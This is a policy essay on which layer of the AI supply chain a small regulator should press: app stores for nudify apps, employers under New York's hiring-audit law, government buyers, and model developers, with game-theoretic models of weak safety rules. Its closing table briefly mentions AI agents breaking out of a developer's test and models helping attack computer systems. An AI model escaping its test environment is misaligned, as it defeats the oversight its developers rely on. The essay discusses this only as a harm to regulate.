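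Apple's threat may have worked. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app refused to undress anybody. But British, European and Californian authorities were investigating by then, and X had announced its own restrictions, so the change can't be credited to Apple alone. The change also didn't extend to xAI's interface, which the app store doesn't control. In the same tests, a small chatbot app from a developer in Tokyo sent a photograph to that interface and got back a topless picture. The developer, who said he had no idea Grok could do this, then tightened the settings.

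Apple gave X and Grok several attempts to comply, as Gap did with failing factories, which is a sensible way to treat a lead firm's customers. Many of the small apps on the January list disappeared. Because Apple kept its threat secret until April, the threat deterred no other app builders.

### A ban that needs the stores

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as 高 reported. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

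Such fines mean little to the people behind the disguised network. Wired traced it to a company registered in Hong Kong, which didn't answer emails and whose public links to the apps seemed to disappear after journalists got in touch. Of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, only three had developers in the United States, while India, China and Vietnam were among the most common locations. European officials can't easily collect money from a disposable company on another continent, but they can ask Apple and Google to stop distributing its apps.

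The ban probably doesn't cover the stores, since it applies to those who put a system on the market or use it, and a store lists other people's products. The EU's Digital Services Act fills part of the gap. A platform that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly loses its protection from liability, and a letter naming the app would give it that knowledge. The two stores also count as very large platforms, which must reduce the risks their services create or face fines of up to 6% of turnover, which for Apple could be about $25 billion. Both stores could have earned at most $35 million in commission from all the apps on the January list, so neither has much money at stake in keeping such apps or looking for them. The main difficulty for the AI Office is that it would have to persuade other Commission staff, who enforce the Digital Services Act, to act.

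### Making the stores check ages

Several American states have passed laws that give app stores a role in checking users' ages. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas, Louisiana and California followed the same year. The Utah and Texas laws require a store to establish each user's age group, link a child's account to a parent's, obtain the parent's consent for every download or purchase, and tell the app's developer the user's age group. California's law requires much less. Whoever sets up the device states the user's age, and the operating system passes the age group to apps, but the law doesn't require proof of age or parental consent for each download.

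Apple objected that the Texas law would make adults hand over personal details to download a weather app. In December 2025, days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He compared the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a child could buy a book. Texas appealed to a court that had upheld the state's age checks for pornographic websites, a decision the Supreme Court affirmed in June 2025. The app store law differs mainly in covering every app rather than only pornography.

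The Texas ruling was preliminary and didn't bind other states. Utah's main duties were due to begin in May 2026, and parents were due to gain a right to sue at the end of that year. California's law was written to apply from 1 January 2027, and it offers fewer grounds for a legal challenge because it doesn't block any downloads.

One advantage of checking ages in an app store is that the store can check a user once and pass the result to every app, so thousands of developers don't have to ask for identity documents. Social media companies such as Meta supported laws requiring stores to do this, probably because the laws give the work to the stores instead of to them.

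In the October tests, all four accounts had told the stores that their owner was 13, so a better age check would have changed nothing. The apps got through because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own products. With parental controls switched on, the Apple account downloaded 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026). Under the Texas law a parent would have received a request, but it would have described the app as suitable for a 13-year-old. A law that made stores test a sample of ratings would have helped more and interfered less with adults.

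Free speech protections also limit other laws in this area. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on election deepfakes as too broad, while nearly all states have laws against sexual deepfakes. A store can ban more than a US legislature can, because the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, but it does bind officials who pressure them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the National Rifle Association had a plausible case against a New York financial regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. An American regulator that writes to a store about an app therefore needs to cite a law the app is breaking.

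### Cutting off the money

Card companies and payment processors can cut off a website as well as an app, so they cover much of what the stores miss. Civitai, a site where people share open-weight models for making images, lost its card processor in May 2025 when the processor stopped serving sites with AI-generated explicit material, legal or not. Civitai had already tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies, and the same month it banned models built to imitate real people. It stayed online and looked for other ways to take payments, including cryptocurrency.

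Pressure from payment companies changed a site that had resisted years of criticism, without a court or regulator stepping in. It also hurt legal content along with harmful content, because a payment processor sees the merchant and the amount but not the picture. Payment companies are therefore better at stopping a business that exists to sell fake nudes than at correcting one that also sells other things.

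A store can also withhold an operator's revenue, since Apple normally pays developers some weeks after a sale. Losing one listing matters little to an operator that registers about 30 disposable apps and websites a week, as the disguised network did at its peak, but losing a month's revenue would hurt more. If the store froze that revenue when it found a violation and refunded the buyers, the effect would resemble the hot goods embargo on American garments. The store would need to release the money quickly if it turned out to be wrong.

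### Wrongful removal

Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran app review at Apple, argues in essays quoted by Tsai that the company now closes accounts too readily. In his time, he writes, a separate fraud team closed accounts for deception, and only for real fraud. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen reviewers close accounts themselves, with no apparent outside check. He describes a photo app developer who received a notice that named no app, version, date or screenshot. An honest developer could not tell from such a notice what to correct. Shoemaker no longer works at Apple and is judging from the outside.

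Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If Apple suspended 30,000 apps in a year and was wrong 1% of the time, it would wrongly suspend 300 apps. Closing a developer's account also removes their other products. In the EU, stores must give reasons and offer a complaints procedure, with access to an outside dispute body. American developers have no general right to these protections.

Governments can also misuse their power over app stores. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US Justice Department demanded it, though no court had found the app illegal. Companies used to complying with official demands will find it hard to tell legitimate ones from abusive ones.

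Like the largest compute providers, the stores have commercial interests in the firms they judge. Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone, and in August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging among other things that the App Store's rankings favoured ChatGPT. Removing Grok five months later would have looked to xAI like retaliation, which may partly explain why Apple moved so cautiously.

A regulator that presses the stores could limit these dangers by publishing its letters and asking for a public test. The four-picture test would work for face-swap apps. Removal notices would then state the version, the date and the output that failed, and someone outside the review team would hear appeals. Small developers would get the same chance as X and Grok to fix their apps.

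### Where a store is worth pressing

Pressing app stores makes sense for harms that many small, distant developers cause and that a stranger can reproduce on a phone in a few minutes. Fake nudes qualify, and so might dangerous doses from a consumer health app, if the regulator supplied the test questions. Companion apps that imitate real people are a harder case. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* counts almost 500 companion apps, and a reviewer can't tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed to be imitated.

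App stores are a poor place to regulate general chatbots, because a store can only threaten to remove the whole product, and users can open the same chatbot in a browser. Most hiring tools and hospital notes software never go through app store review, so the decision to refuse them falls to the organisation that buys them.

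## Testing large deployers as the chokepoint

Deployers choose the finished product and decide how their staff use it. A regulator can therefore press them to change their own conduct, for example by making employers check hiring software for bias. It can also press large buyers to demand changes from their vendors, as wage inspectors did with clothing manufacturers. The five tests give quite different results for the two approaches.

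| Test | Pressing deployers over their own conduct | Pressing large buyers to press vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor, with many thousands of employers, hospitals and banks | Better, since governments buy in bulk and a handful of purchasing organisations negotiate for most American hospitals |
| Control | Full control over who uses the tool and how much its output counts | Can refuse to buy or renew, but can't alter the product |
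| Visibility | The best in the chain, though each deployer sees only its own cases | Only what the vendor shows, unless the contract allows tests |
| Exposure | Fines, discrimination claims, orders to stop using a tool | Little, unless the law makes buyers answer for what they buy |
| Substitutes | A deployer can claim that a person makes the decision | A vendor can sell to less demanding buyers or make a special version |

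### What New York City asks of employers

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the longest-running test of putting pressure on deployers over their own conduct. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers private employers and city agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion.

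According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the hiring tool for bias every year, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and candidates must be told that the employer will use the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

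The city's rules are also easy for employers to avoid. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the software's score and a manager's opinion equal weight is not covered, and employers set the weights themselves. Like a franchisor that loosens its control, an employer can escape the duty by saying that its managers decide.

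Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 New York employers in January 2024 and found published audit results from only 18 (Maurer, 2024, *New York City AI Law Is a Bust*). Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) found a total of 116 public audits by early November 2024, and had great difficulty locating them.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other 373 broke the law, decided that it didn't cover them, or used no such tool, so 18 out of 391 can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The published ratios also don't measure how much discrimination there is, because employers with bad results have the most reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them.

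### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller later audited.

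Part of the reason was the city's 311 telephone line. The Comptroller's auditors called it posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A better telephone line would not have helped much, though. A rejected applicant gets a standard email or hears nothing, and can't tell whether software was involved. The law tries to solve this by requiring a notice to candidates, but an employer that ignores the law also leaves out the notice. So the people with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to know it. Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in 2026, described the same problem with personalised prices: "The company sees everyone while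 each of us sees only ourselves" (Levine (2026), in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*).

The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and the public posting. Some companies may account for several of these. All 32 had posted audits, so the recheck provides no evidence about the far larger number that had not.

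Lack of staff only partly excuses the department, because this review was mostly desk work. The department had an enforcement workbook but did not use it, and it did not ask the city's technology office for help. Its previous commissioner had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

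In reply to the audit, the department cited its limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It would not have such evidence, because it waits for complaints that hardly anyone can make. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully what the auditors had found.

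Relatively few inspections would have been enough to deter a small group of employers from skipping bias audits. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year. If an audit hypothetically costs $20,000, skipping it saves money on average unless the chance of a full-year fine is above 20,000 / 547,500, or about 3.7% a year. With one complaint a year among the 391 employers in the Cornell sample, each employer's chance is about 0.26%. Fifteen randomly chosen examinations a year would raise it to 3.8%, if each one detected any violation and led to the maximum fine. For 10,000 employers, the department would need about 370 examinations a year.

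Officials could also find employers through the firms that sell hiring software. Vendors are far fewer than employers, and each knows which New York customers have turned on its scoring feature. The Comptroller's auditors did something similar when they searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and users of such tools.

The department could always investigate without a complaint, but it may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The law firm, which benefits when its clients are worried, advises companies to list their hiring tools.

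### Colorado and Europe

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November in *A view from DC* (2026), and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

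Colorado's new law drops the duty to take reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining duties concern information. Deployers must tell people before they use automated tools in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care, according to 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見*, on Yam News. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it, and to say how to request a human review. Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose and limits. In discrimination cases, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended.

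This is better designed for complaints than New York's law, since the explanation goes to the person who lost out. But a deployer that breaks the law can still send nothing, and only the attorney general, not individuals, can enforce the act. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030 a firm has 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. A first offence that a firm can pass off as a mistake therefore costs it nothing, as was true for sewing contractors.

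The attorney general's office has also announced that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the announcement is not binding and does not define its terms, and asks for a delay of at least a year or a written grace period. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the worse problem for the regulator is that firms can infer that ordinary carelessness is safe for now. A small office would do better not to announce what it will ignore and to open a few ordinary cases at random.

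Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, however much weight the software had in the decision, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). That removes the New York loophole, but someone still has to get the employer's hiring data to show the effect.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of deployers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit tools. They must arrange human oversight, train staff, check that the input data are relevant, monitor the system and suspend it if it poses a risk, according to Teichmann. For standalone systems, these duties now begin in December 2027. Some notice duties already apply. Since August, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements has had to put up a sign, according to 高. But national authorities must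 enforce the duties on deployers, and most member states had not named a single point of contact by March 2026. Several countries could reach December 2027 with nobody assigned to look for breaches, as was the case in New York when its law began.

### Buyers in the place of clothing brands

Large buyers, unlike model developers, can be strict without losing sales, and the Chilean tax audits suggest that pressure on them would reach their suppliers. Governments are the largest buyers a regulator might hope to use, and they have begun to write AI terms into their purchasing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI systems unless they tested them before use, monitored them and kept people in charge. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, it told agencies to bar vendors from training publicly available models on non-public government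 data without consent, and to avoid contracts that lock agencies in to one vendor.

The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, much like the AI Act. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that adopts them can demand in 2026 what the law won't require until the end of 2027. The Act will also forbid public authorities to use certain high-risk systems that the vendor has not entered in an EU register, and purchasing departments can easily check the register.

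AI rules are of little use to a government that doesn't know which AI tools it has bought. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). State auditors found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had left its facial recognition software off the list, and that the Office for the Aging had given older people a talking AI companion under a contract with no data protection terms. The prison department's vendor claimed to have reduced bias in software that monitors inmates' phone calls, but the auditors couldn't verify it (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025)). A buyer in that position can't press its vendor, because it has no contractual right to see test results.

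One large customer can get a vendor to change a product for everyone. The best example comes from office software. In 2018 consultants for the Dutch Ministry of Justice found that Microsoft's Office programs, which the Dutch government had on about 300,000 computers, were sending the company data about how civil servants used them. The ministry negotiated changes to the programs and the contract, and in November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer the new privacy terms to all its commercial customers worldwide. A single purchasing office achieved this, although it had the backing of European privacy law, which carries large fines.

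Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found a similar effect in construction. After Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, private builders in those cities adopted it more often, and more local suppliers trained in it. The cities' demand gave architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard, which they could then offer to other clients.

A change made for one large buyer doesn't always reach the vendor's other customers. Cloud companies run separate data centres with stricter security for the US government, while their other customers stay on the ordinary service. Anthropic has made special versions of its models for national security agencies. A vendor will probably keep one version when a second would be expensive to maintain and the change doesn't annoy other customers. A check for missing pages in a notes program meets both conditions, so most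 app builders would probably ship it to every hospital. By contrast, a contractual right to inspect the vendor's test records belongs only to the buyer that negotiated it.

Pressing a large buyer has an advantage over inspecting app builders because the buyer can reach many vendors at once. The spread to other customers is not by itself an advantage, because an app builder that corrects its product after an inspection will also send the correction to every customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group buys 40 AI products and that pressing the group takes as much work as five inspections. If half the vendors add the test, the regulator has changed 20 products with that work. If only five do, inspecting five vendors directly would have achieved as much.

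### When the largest buyer wants something else

Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It refused to drop them, and at the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were split.

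Here the buyer used its purchasing power to remove a vendor's limits on use. A safety regulator can't assume that the government's purchasing officers share its goals, and it can seldom give orders to a defence ministry. The dispute also shows that bargaining power depends on having alternatives. The Pentagon could turn to another developer almost at once, and Anthropic had enough other customers to risk a contract worth up to $200 million. A small app builder that depends on two hospital contracts could not have refused a similar demand.

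Government purchasing rules can also spread political aims. A July 2025 executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and later guidance directed them to write this into contracts. Developers may find it easier to train one model that meets the requirement than to maintain a second, so a government's idea of neutrality could spread to ordinary users in the same way as Microsoft's privacy terms.

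### Countries without model developers

Most countries have no leading model developer at home to regulate. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that these "deployer states" still have power because the businesses that adapt and use the models are in their jurisdiction. A country can fine a local bank without help from abroad. Because there are many such firms, they are less able than a few very large companies to hire away the regulator's experts or lobby together for lenient treatment. Firms that obey the rules also want their competitors to obey them, so they can help with enforcement.

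New York City is a fair test, although it isn't a state and the United States does have AI developers. The city's employers are within legal reach, numerous, and in competition for staff, yet enforcement still failed. Employers that had paid for a bias audit could see which rivals had not posted one, but, like the Cornell researchers, they couldn't tell whether those rivals were breaking the law. The department supposedly had a better chance of hiring experts, but it was never given the money to do so. The argument about legal reach holds up, but New York lacked officials assigned to investigate employers and a way for them to see what employers were doing.

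Hacker and colleagues also acknowledge that deployers can't reduce some risks of general-purpose models, and they consider it uncertain whether a state can gain much bargaining power by buying in bulk. They put more hope in coalitions that shape international technical standards, on which each country's standards body usually has one vote. That could work for the AI Act, since a system that follows the recognised standards counts as complying, but companies also send their engineers to the committees that write them.

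The Dutch case suggests that Hacker and colleagues may be too cautious about buying power. A country of 17 million people changed a giant company's terms when a strong law and a large order supported the same demands. But a deployer state can't secure supply through its own deployers. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers abroad depended on a decision made in Washington.

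### Harm that begins with the use

Some harms come from what the deployer does with a product that works as its makers intended. One way to recognise them is to ask whether a more careful deployer would cause the same harm with the same product. Two employers may get the same ranking of job applicants from the same model and program. One uses it to decide which applications to read first, while the other rejects the bottom thirty unread. The app builder could remove the bulk-reject button, but the second employer could still copy the list into a spreadsheet and reject applicants there.

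Even where the product is partly at fault, the deployer's choice can matter more. Suppose a notes program omits the allergy for 20 of every 1,000 patients who have one. If doctors check each summary against the record and catch 19 of the omissions, one patient is left at risk, compared with 20 at a hospital that has dropped the check to save time. If the model developer halves the error rate, the hospital without the check still leaves ten patients at risk, ten times as many as the hospital that checked summaries from the worse model.

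Pressing developers or app stores can't restore the check, so a regulator that cares about such harms has to press deployers, and with few officials it should choose those that make decisions about the most people. It doesn't need to understand the model. Recruitment software commonly records when somebody opens an application, so an official could ask the 50 largest employers how many applicants they rejected last year and how many of those applications a person had opened first. An employer that rejected 10,000 people and opened 400 of their applications would find it hard to claim that its managers had made the decisions.

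## Deciding how many layers to press and dividing the staff

A rule for one layer affects firms in other layers and can make them less careful. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares AI rules with food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If inspectors made restaurants check every ingredient but put no duties on large suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks and rely on the restaurants to find bad ingredients. Model developers could do the same if a regulator made demands only of the firms that build on their models.

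### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, turned this worry into a game-theoretic model, in which each firm does what pays it best, given what the other will do. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published it. The model has two firms, a developer and an app builder that adapts the developer's model for one market. They move in a fixed order:

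1. The regulator announces a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety, for one firm or for both.
2. The developer invests and brings its model to some level of safety.
3. The app builder adds to that level or gives up, in which case neither firm earns anything.
4. The product goes on sale, and the firms share the revenue.

In the full version, both firms also invest in performance, but a version with safety alone is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose revenue equals the product's level of safety, the firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

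With no rule, an extra unit of safety brings the builder half a unit of revenue, so the builder stops adding safety when the next unit would cost half a unit. It stops at 0.25, whatever level the developer has reached. The developer also stops at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the builder to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. If the developer invests nothing, the builder must supply all 0.49. That costs it 0.49² = 0.240, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer saves its whole investment and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it stops investing, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

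| Rule | Developer adds | Builder adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the builder | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the builder | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

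Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate their shares under the 0.49 floor, which changes the profits but not the product's safety.

They call a floor "weak" if it is no higher than the level the firms would reach without regulation. In this example, any floor on the builder between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and a floor of 0.38 would cut the product's safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved.

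A floor above 0.5 can't backfire in this sense, because a product that doesn't meet it can't reach the market. A floor of 1 on the builder alone would make the product as safe as the two floors in the last row would. But the developer would take all the gain, and a builder left with no profit would have good reason to invent test results. The model excludes this by assuming penalties strict enough to make every firm comply, which a regulator with 36 officials can't count on.

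In the last row, floors on both firms raise each firm's profit by a third and double the product's safety. The firms could not reach this result through promises alone. If the developer went up to 0.5 on its own, the builder would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5, and the developer would end up worse off. The developer foresees this and holds back. With floors on both, each can invest knowing that the other must too, which Laufer and colleagues call a commitment device.

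This gain depends on buyers paying more for a safer product. A hospital that can't tell which notes program misses fewer allergies won't pay extra for the better one, and then the floors only add costs for both firms. The floors may still be worth having for the patients, but the regulator shouldn't expect the firms to welcome them.

The backfiring itself doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this general form, some weak floor on the builder backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. Later in the paper, they extend the proof to many games with both safety and performance. In those games, backfiring can also happen when both firms face floors, but not when only the developer does.

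It can also spread to products that no rule covers. Suppose the developer serves three equal sectors, with the same costs and shares as before. Without a rule, it invests 0.75 and every product reaches a safety of 1. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.9 for medical software alone, the developer cuts its investment to 0.5, because extra safety no longer earns it anything in medicine. Safety falls to 0.9 for the medical product and to 0.75 for the products in the other two sectors.

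Laufer cautions that the model does not evaluate any existing law and can't be used to choose between liability, audits and taxes. The model has only one developer, so builders can't switch to a rival if that developer cuts corners. It also assumes that each firm can only add to safety, although fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a builder receives.

### A model in which weak rules do nothing

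Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer and several competing app builders and found that regulating the builders did not backfire. A weak minimum safety standard for the builders changed nothing, while a stricter one made products safer. Tsoy thinks these results differ from those of Laufer and colleagues partly because the latter use a simple cost function and leave out competition among builders.

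The answer seems to depend mainly on how an app builder reacts when the developer does less. In the simple game above, the builder adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so any cut by the developer reduces the product's safety by the same amount until the floor stops it. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost the builder money, so it invests in safety until more is no longer worth the price. If the developer does less, the builder makes up the difference. A weak floor then has no effect, because the builder would meet it anyway.

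No one has compared either account with what AI companies do, but a regulator could ask ten builders whether they tested more after switching to a weaker model. A company with a dedicated testing team may well work to a target. One with three programmers probably does the testing it has time for, whichever model it uses, so backfiring seems more likely with small builders.

Tsoy also found that the developer may invest too little in safety. A safer underlying model helps every builder, but each builder negotiates its own fee, so the developer does not collect the full value of what it provides. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the developer never lowers total safety, although a modest one may only shift work from the builders to the developer. A very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks,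 so the result applies best to ordinary faults such as bad advice.

A floor on the builder alone reduces safety in one of the two models, while a floor on the developer alone reduces it in neither. That is a good reason to include developers in the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the economics of accident law that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. It adds that the person who approves the last step is now often liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. A doctor who signs a summary that omits a patient's allergy is one example of such an approver.

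The effects of subsidies and competition policy also depend on the whole chain. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled a developer that serves two competing app builders and asked which policies leave consumers better off. Policies that sharpen price competition help only when computing or data preparation is expensive, because lower prices also reduce the builders' reward for improving their products. Subsidies for computing power help only when those costs are low. Policies that make builders compete on quality always help consumers, though they reduce the builders' profits. The model measures consumers' gains from buying the products, not safety, but it gives some support to publishing test results that let hospitals compare notes programs.

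A legislature can impose duties on two layers without adding much work for the regulator. Checking both layers takes staff, but the regulator needn't split its staff equally between them.

### Dividing 24 officials between developers and deployers

The following numbers are invented. Of the 36 officials, 24 handle cases, and the other 12 do legal work, testing, publicity and management. A developer case takes four person-years, because officials keep it open until the developer has changed its model or terms, which takes longer than examining them. A deployer case takes a quarter of a person-year. The 24 officials can therefore complete 6 developer cases or 96 deployer cases a year.

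Each developer has 2,000 dependent firms, so six developer cases reach 12,000 firms and change 12,000 × s of them, where s is the pass-through. Each deployer case changes the deployer and five neighbours that hear about it, so the 96 deployer cases change 96 × 6 = 576 firms. Pressing developers changes more firms if s is above 576 / 12,000, or 4.8%.

The general formula is the earlier one for pressing a lead firm, with its cost C written as a / b:

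s > a × (1 + r) / (b × D)

Here a and b are the person-years that a developer case and a deployer case take, and r (neighbours changed per case) and D (dependent firms per developer) are as before. The number of officials cancels out, so the threshold is the same for an office of 160 as for one of 36, at least until the larger office runs out of large developers.

Three complications raise the threshold.

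Some dependent firms may switch to open-weight models when the developer starts making demands. If a share w of them leaves, only D × (1 − w) firms remain within reach. If the careless ones leave, the remaining customers could look better even if none of them has changed. Leaving may also make a builder's product worse if its new model has weaker safeguards. If a tenth of the firms leave, and each does half as much damage as a complying firm does good, the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 11%.

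Litigation raises the average staff time per developer case. If one developer case in four goes to court and takes another 24 person-years, the average rises from 4 person-years to 10. One such lawsuit, spread over three years, would occupy eight officials, a third of the case staff. Delay also matters, because a court order about one version of a model is of little use if the developer has replaced that version twice before the order arrives.

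Finally, the developer may be able to affect only some of the harm. If f is the share of harmful cases it can affect, the regulator has to divide the threshold by f. The developer can do little about an employer that rejects applicants unread, so f is close to zero for that harm.

| Change to the example | Pass-through needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Deployer cases influence no neighbours | 0.8% |
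| 40% of dependent firms switch to open-weight models | 8% |
| One developer case in four goes to court | 12% |
| Both the switching and the court cases | 20% |
| Developer can affect only a tenth of the harm | 48% |
| Switching, court cases and a tenth of the harm | 200%, which is impossible |

Whether 4.8% is a low bar depends on what the regulator asks for. If the developer only has to correct its own model, even the 48% in the table may be achievable. If customers have to do the work, the effects found in other industries range from none in the Chilean tax audits to 22 percentage points at Gap's suppliers.

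Developers also differ greatly in size, so the regulator should compare them with deployers one at a time. Suppose that pass-through is 10% and that the six largest developers have 2,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500, 200 and 100 dependent firms. Pressing them would change 200, 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 firms. Each developer case takes four person-years, which is enough for 16 deployer cases that change 96 firms in total. Only the three largest developers would each change more firms than that.

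The best division is therefore 12 officials on the three largest developers and 12 on deployers. It would change 500 firms through developers and 288 through 48 deployer cases, or 788 in all. Putting all 24 officials on developers would change 580 firms, and putting them all on deployers 576. The split does better because the fourth, fifth and sixth developers have too few customers to justify a long case.

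This counts every firm equally, although a mistake at a hospital group matters more than one at a small clinic. Where the regulator has figures on patients or job applicants, it should count those instead. The example also overstates the reach of deployer cases, because 48 cases in a few trades would reach some of the same neighbouring firms.

Overseeing compute providers and app stores takes far fewer staff, provided the regulator gives those companies narrow jobs. The 12 officials who don't handle cases could read the providers' customer lists and test face-swap apps.

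### Which layer to press for which harm

The size of a regulator's staff is a poor guide to where a particular harm is easiest to stop. As a rule of thumb, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest restrictions near the chips and models for harms that an official can recognise without knowing the circumstances, and restrictions near the user for harms that depend on the circumstances. Upstream restrictions are also blunter, since a limit on chips affects medical research as much as weapons work.

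| Harm | Press first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agents break out of a test | Model developers | Only the developer runs and can stop the test; a compute provider can shut down the machines in an emergency |
| A closed model helps customers attack computer systems | Model developers | They can refuse requests and close accounts |
| An unknown company trains a very capable model | Compute providers | Their bills reveal large training runs before release |
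| An open-weight model has dangerous abilities | Model developers, before release | Nobody can recall the copies afterwards |
| A model overlooks allergies in every medical program | Model developers | One correction reaches all customers on the new version |
| One notes program leaves out a page of the record | Large deployers, as buyers | They can test the whole program and refuse to buy it |
| Small, distant sellers offer fake-nude apps | App stores | Two firms cover most phones, and a stranger can test the apps |
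| Employers reject applicants without reading their applications | Large deployers | They make the decision and hold the records |

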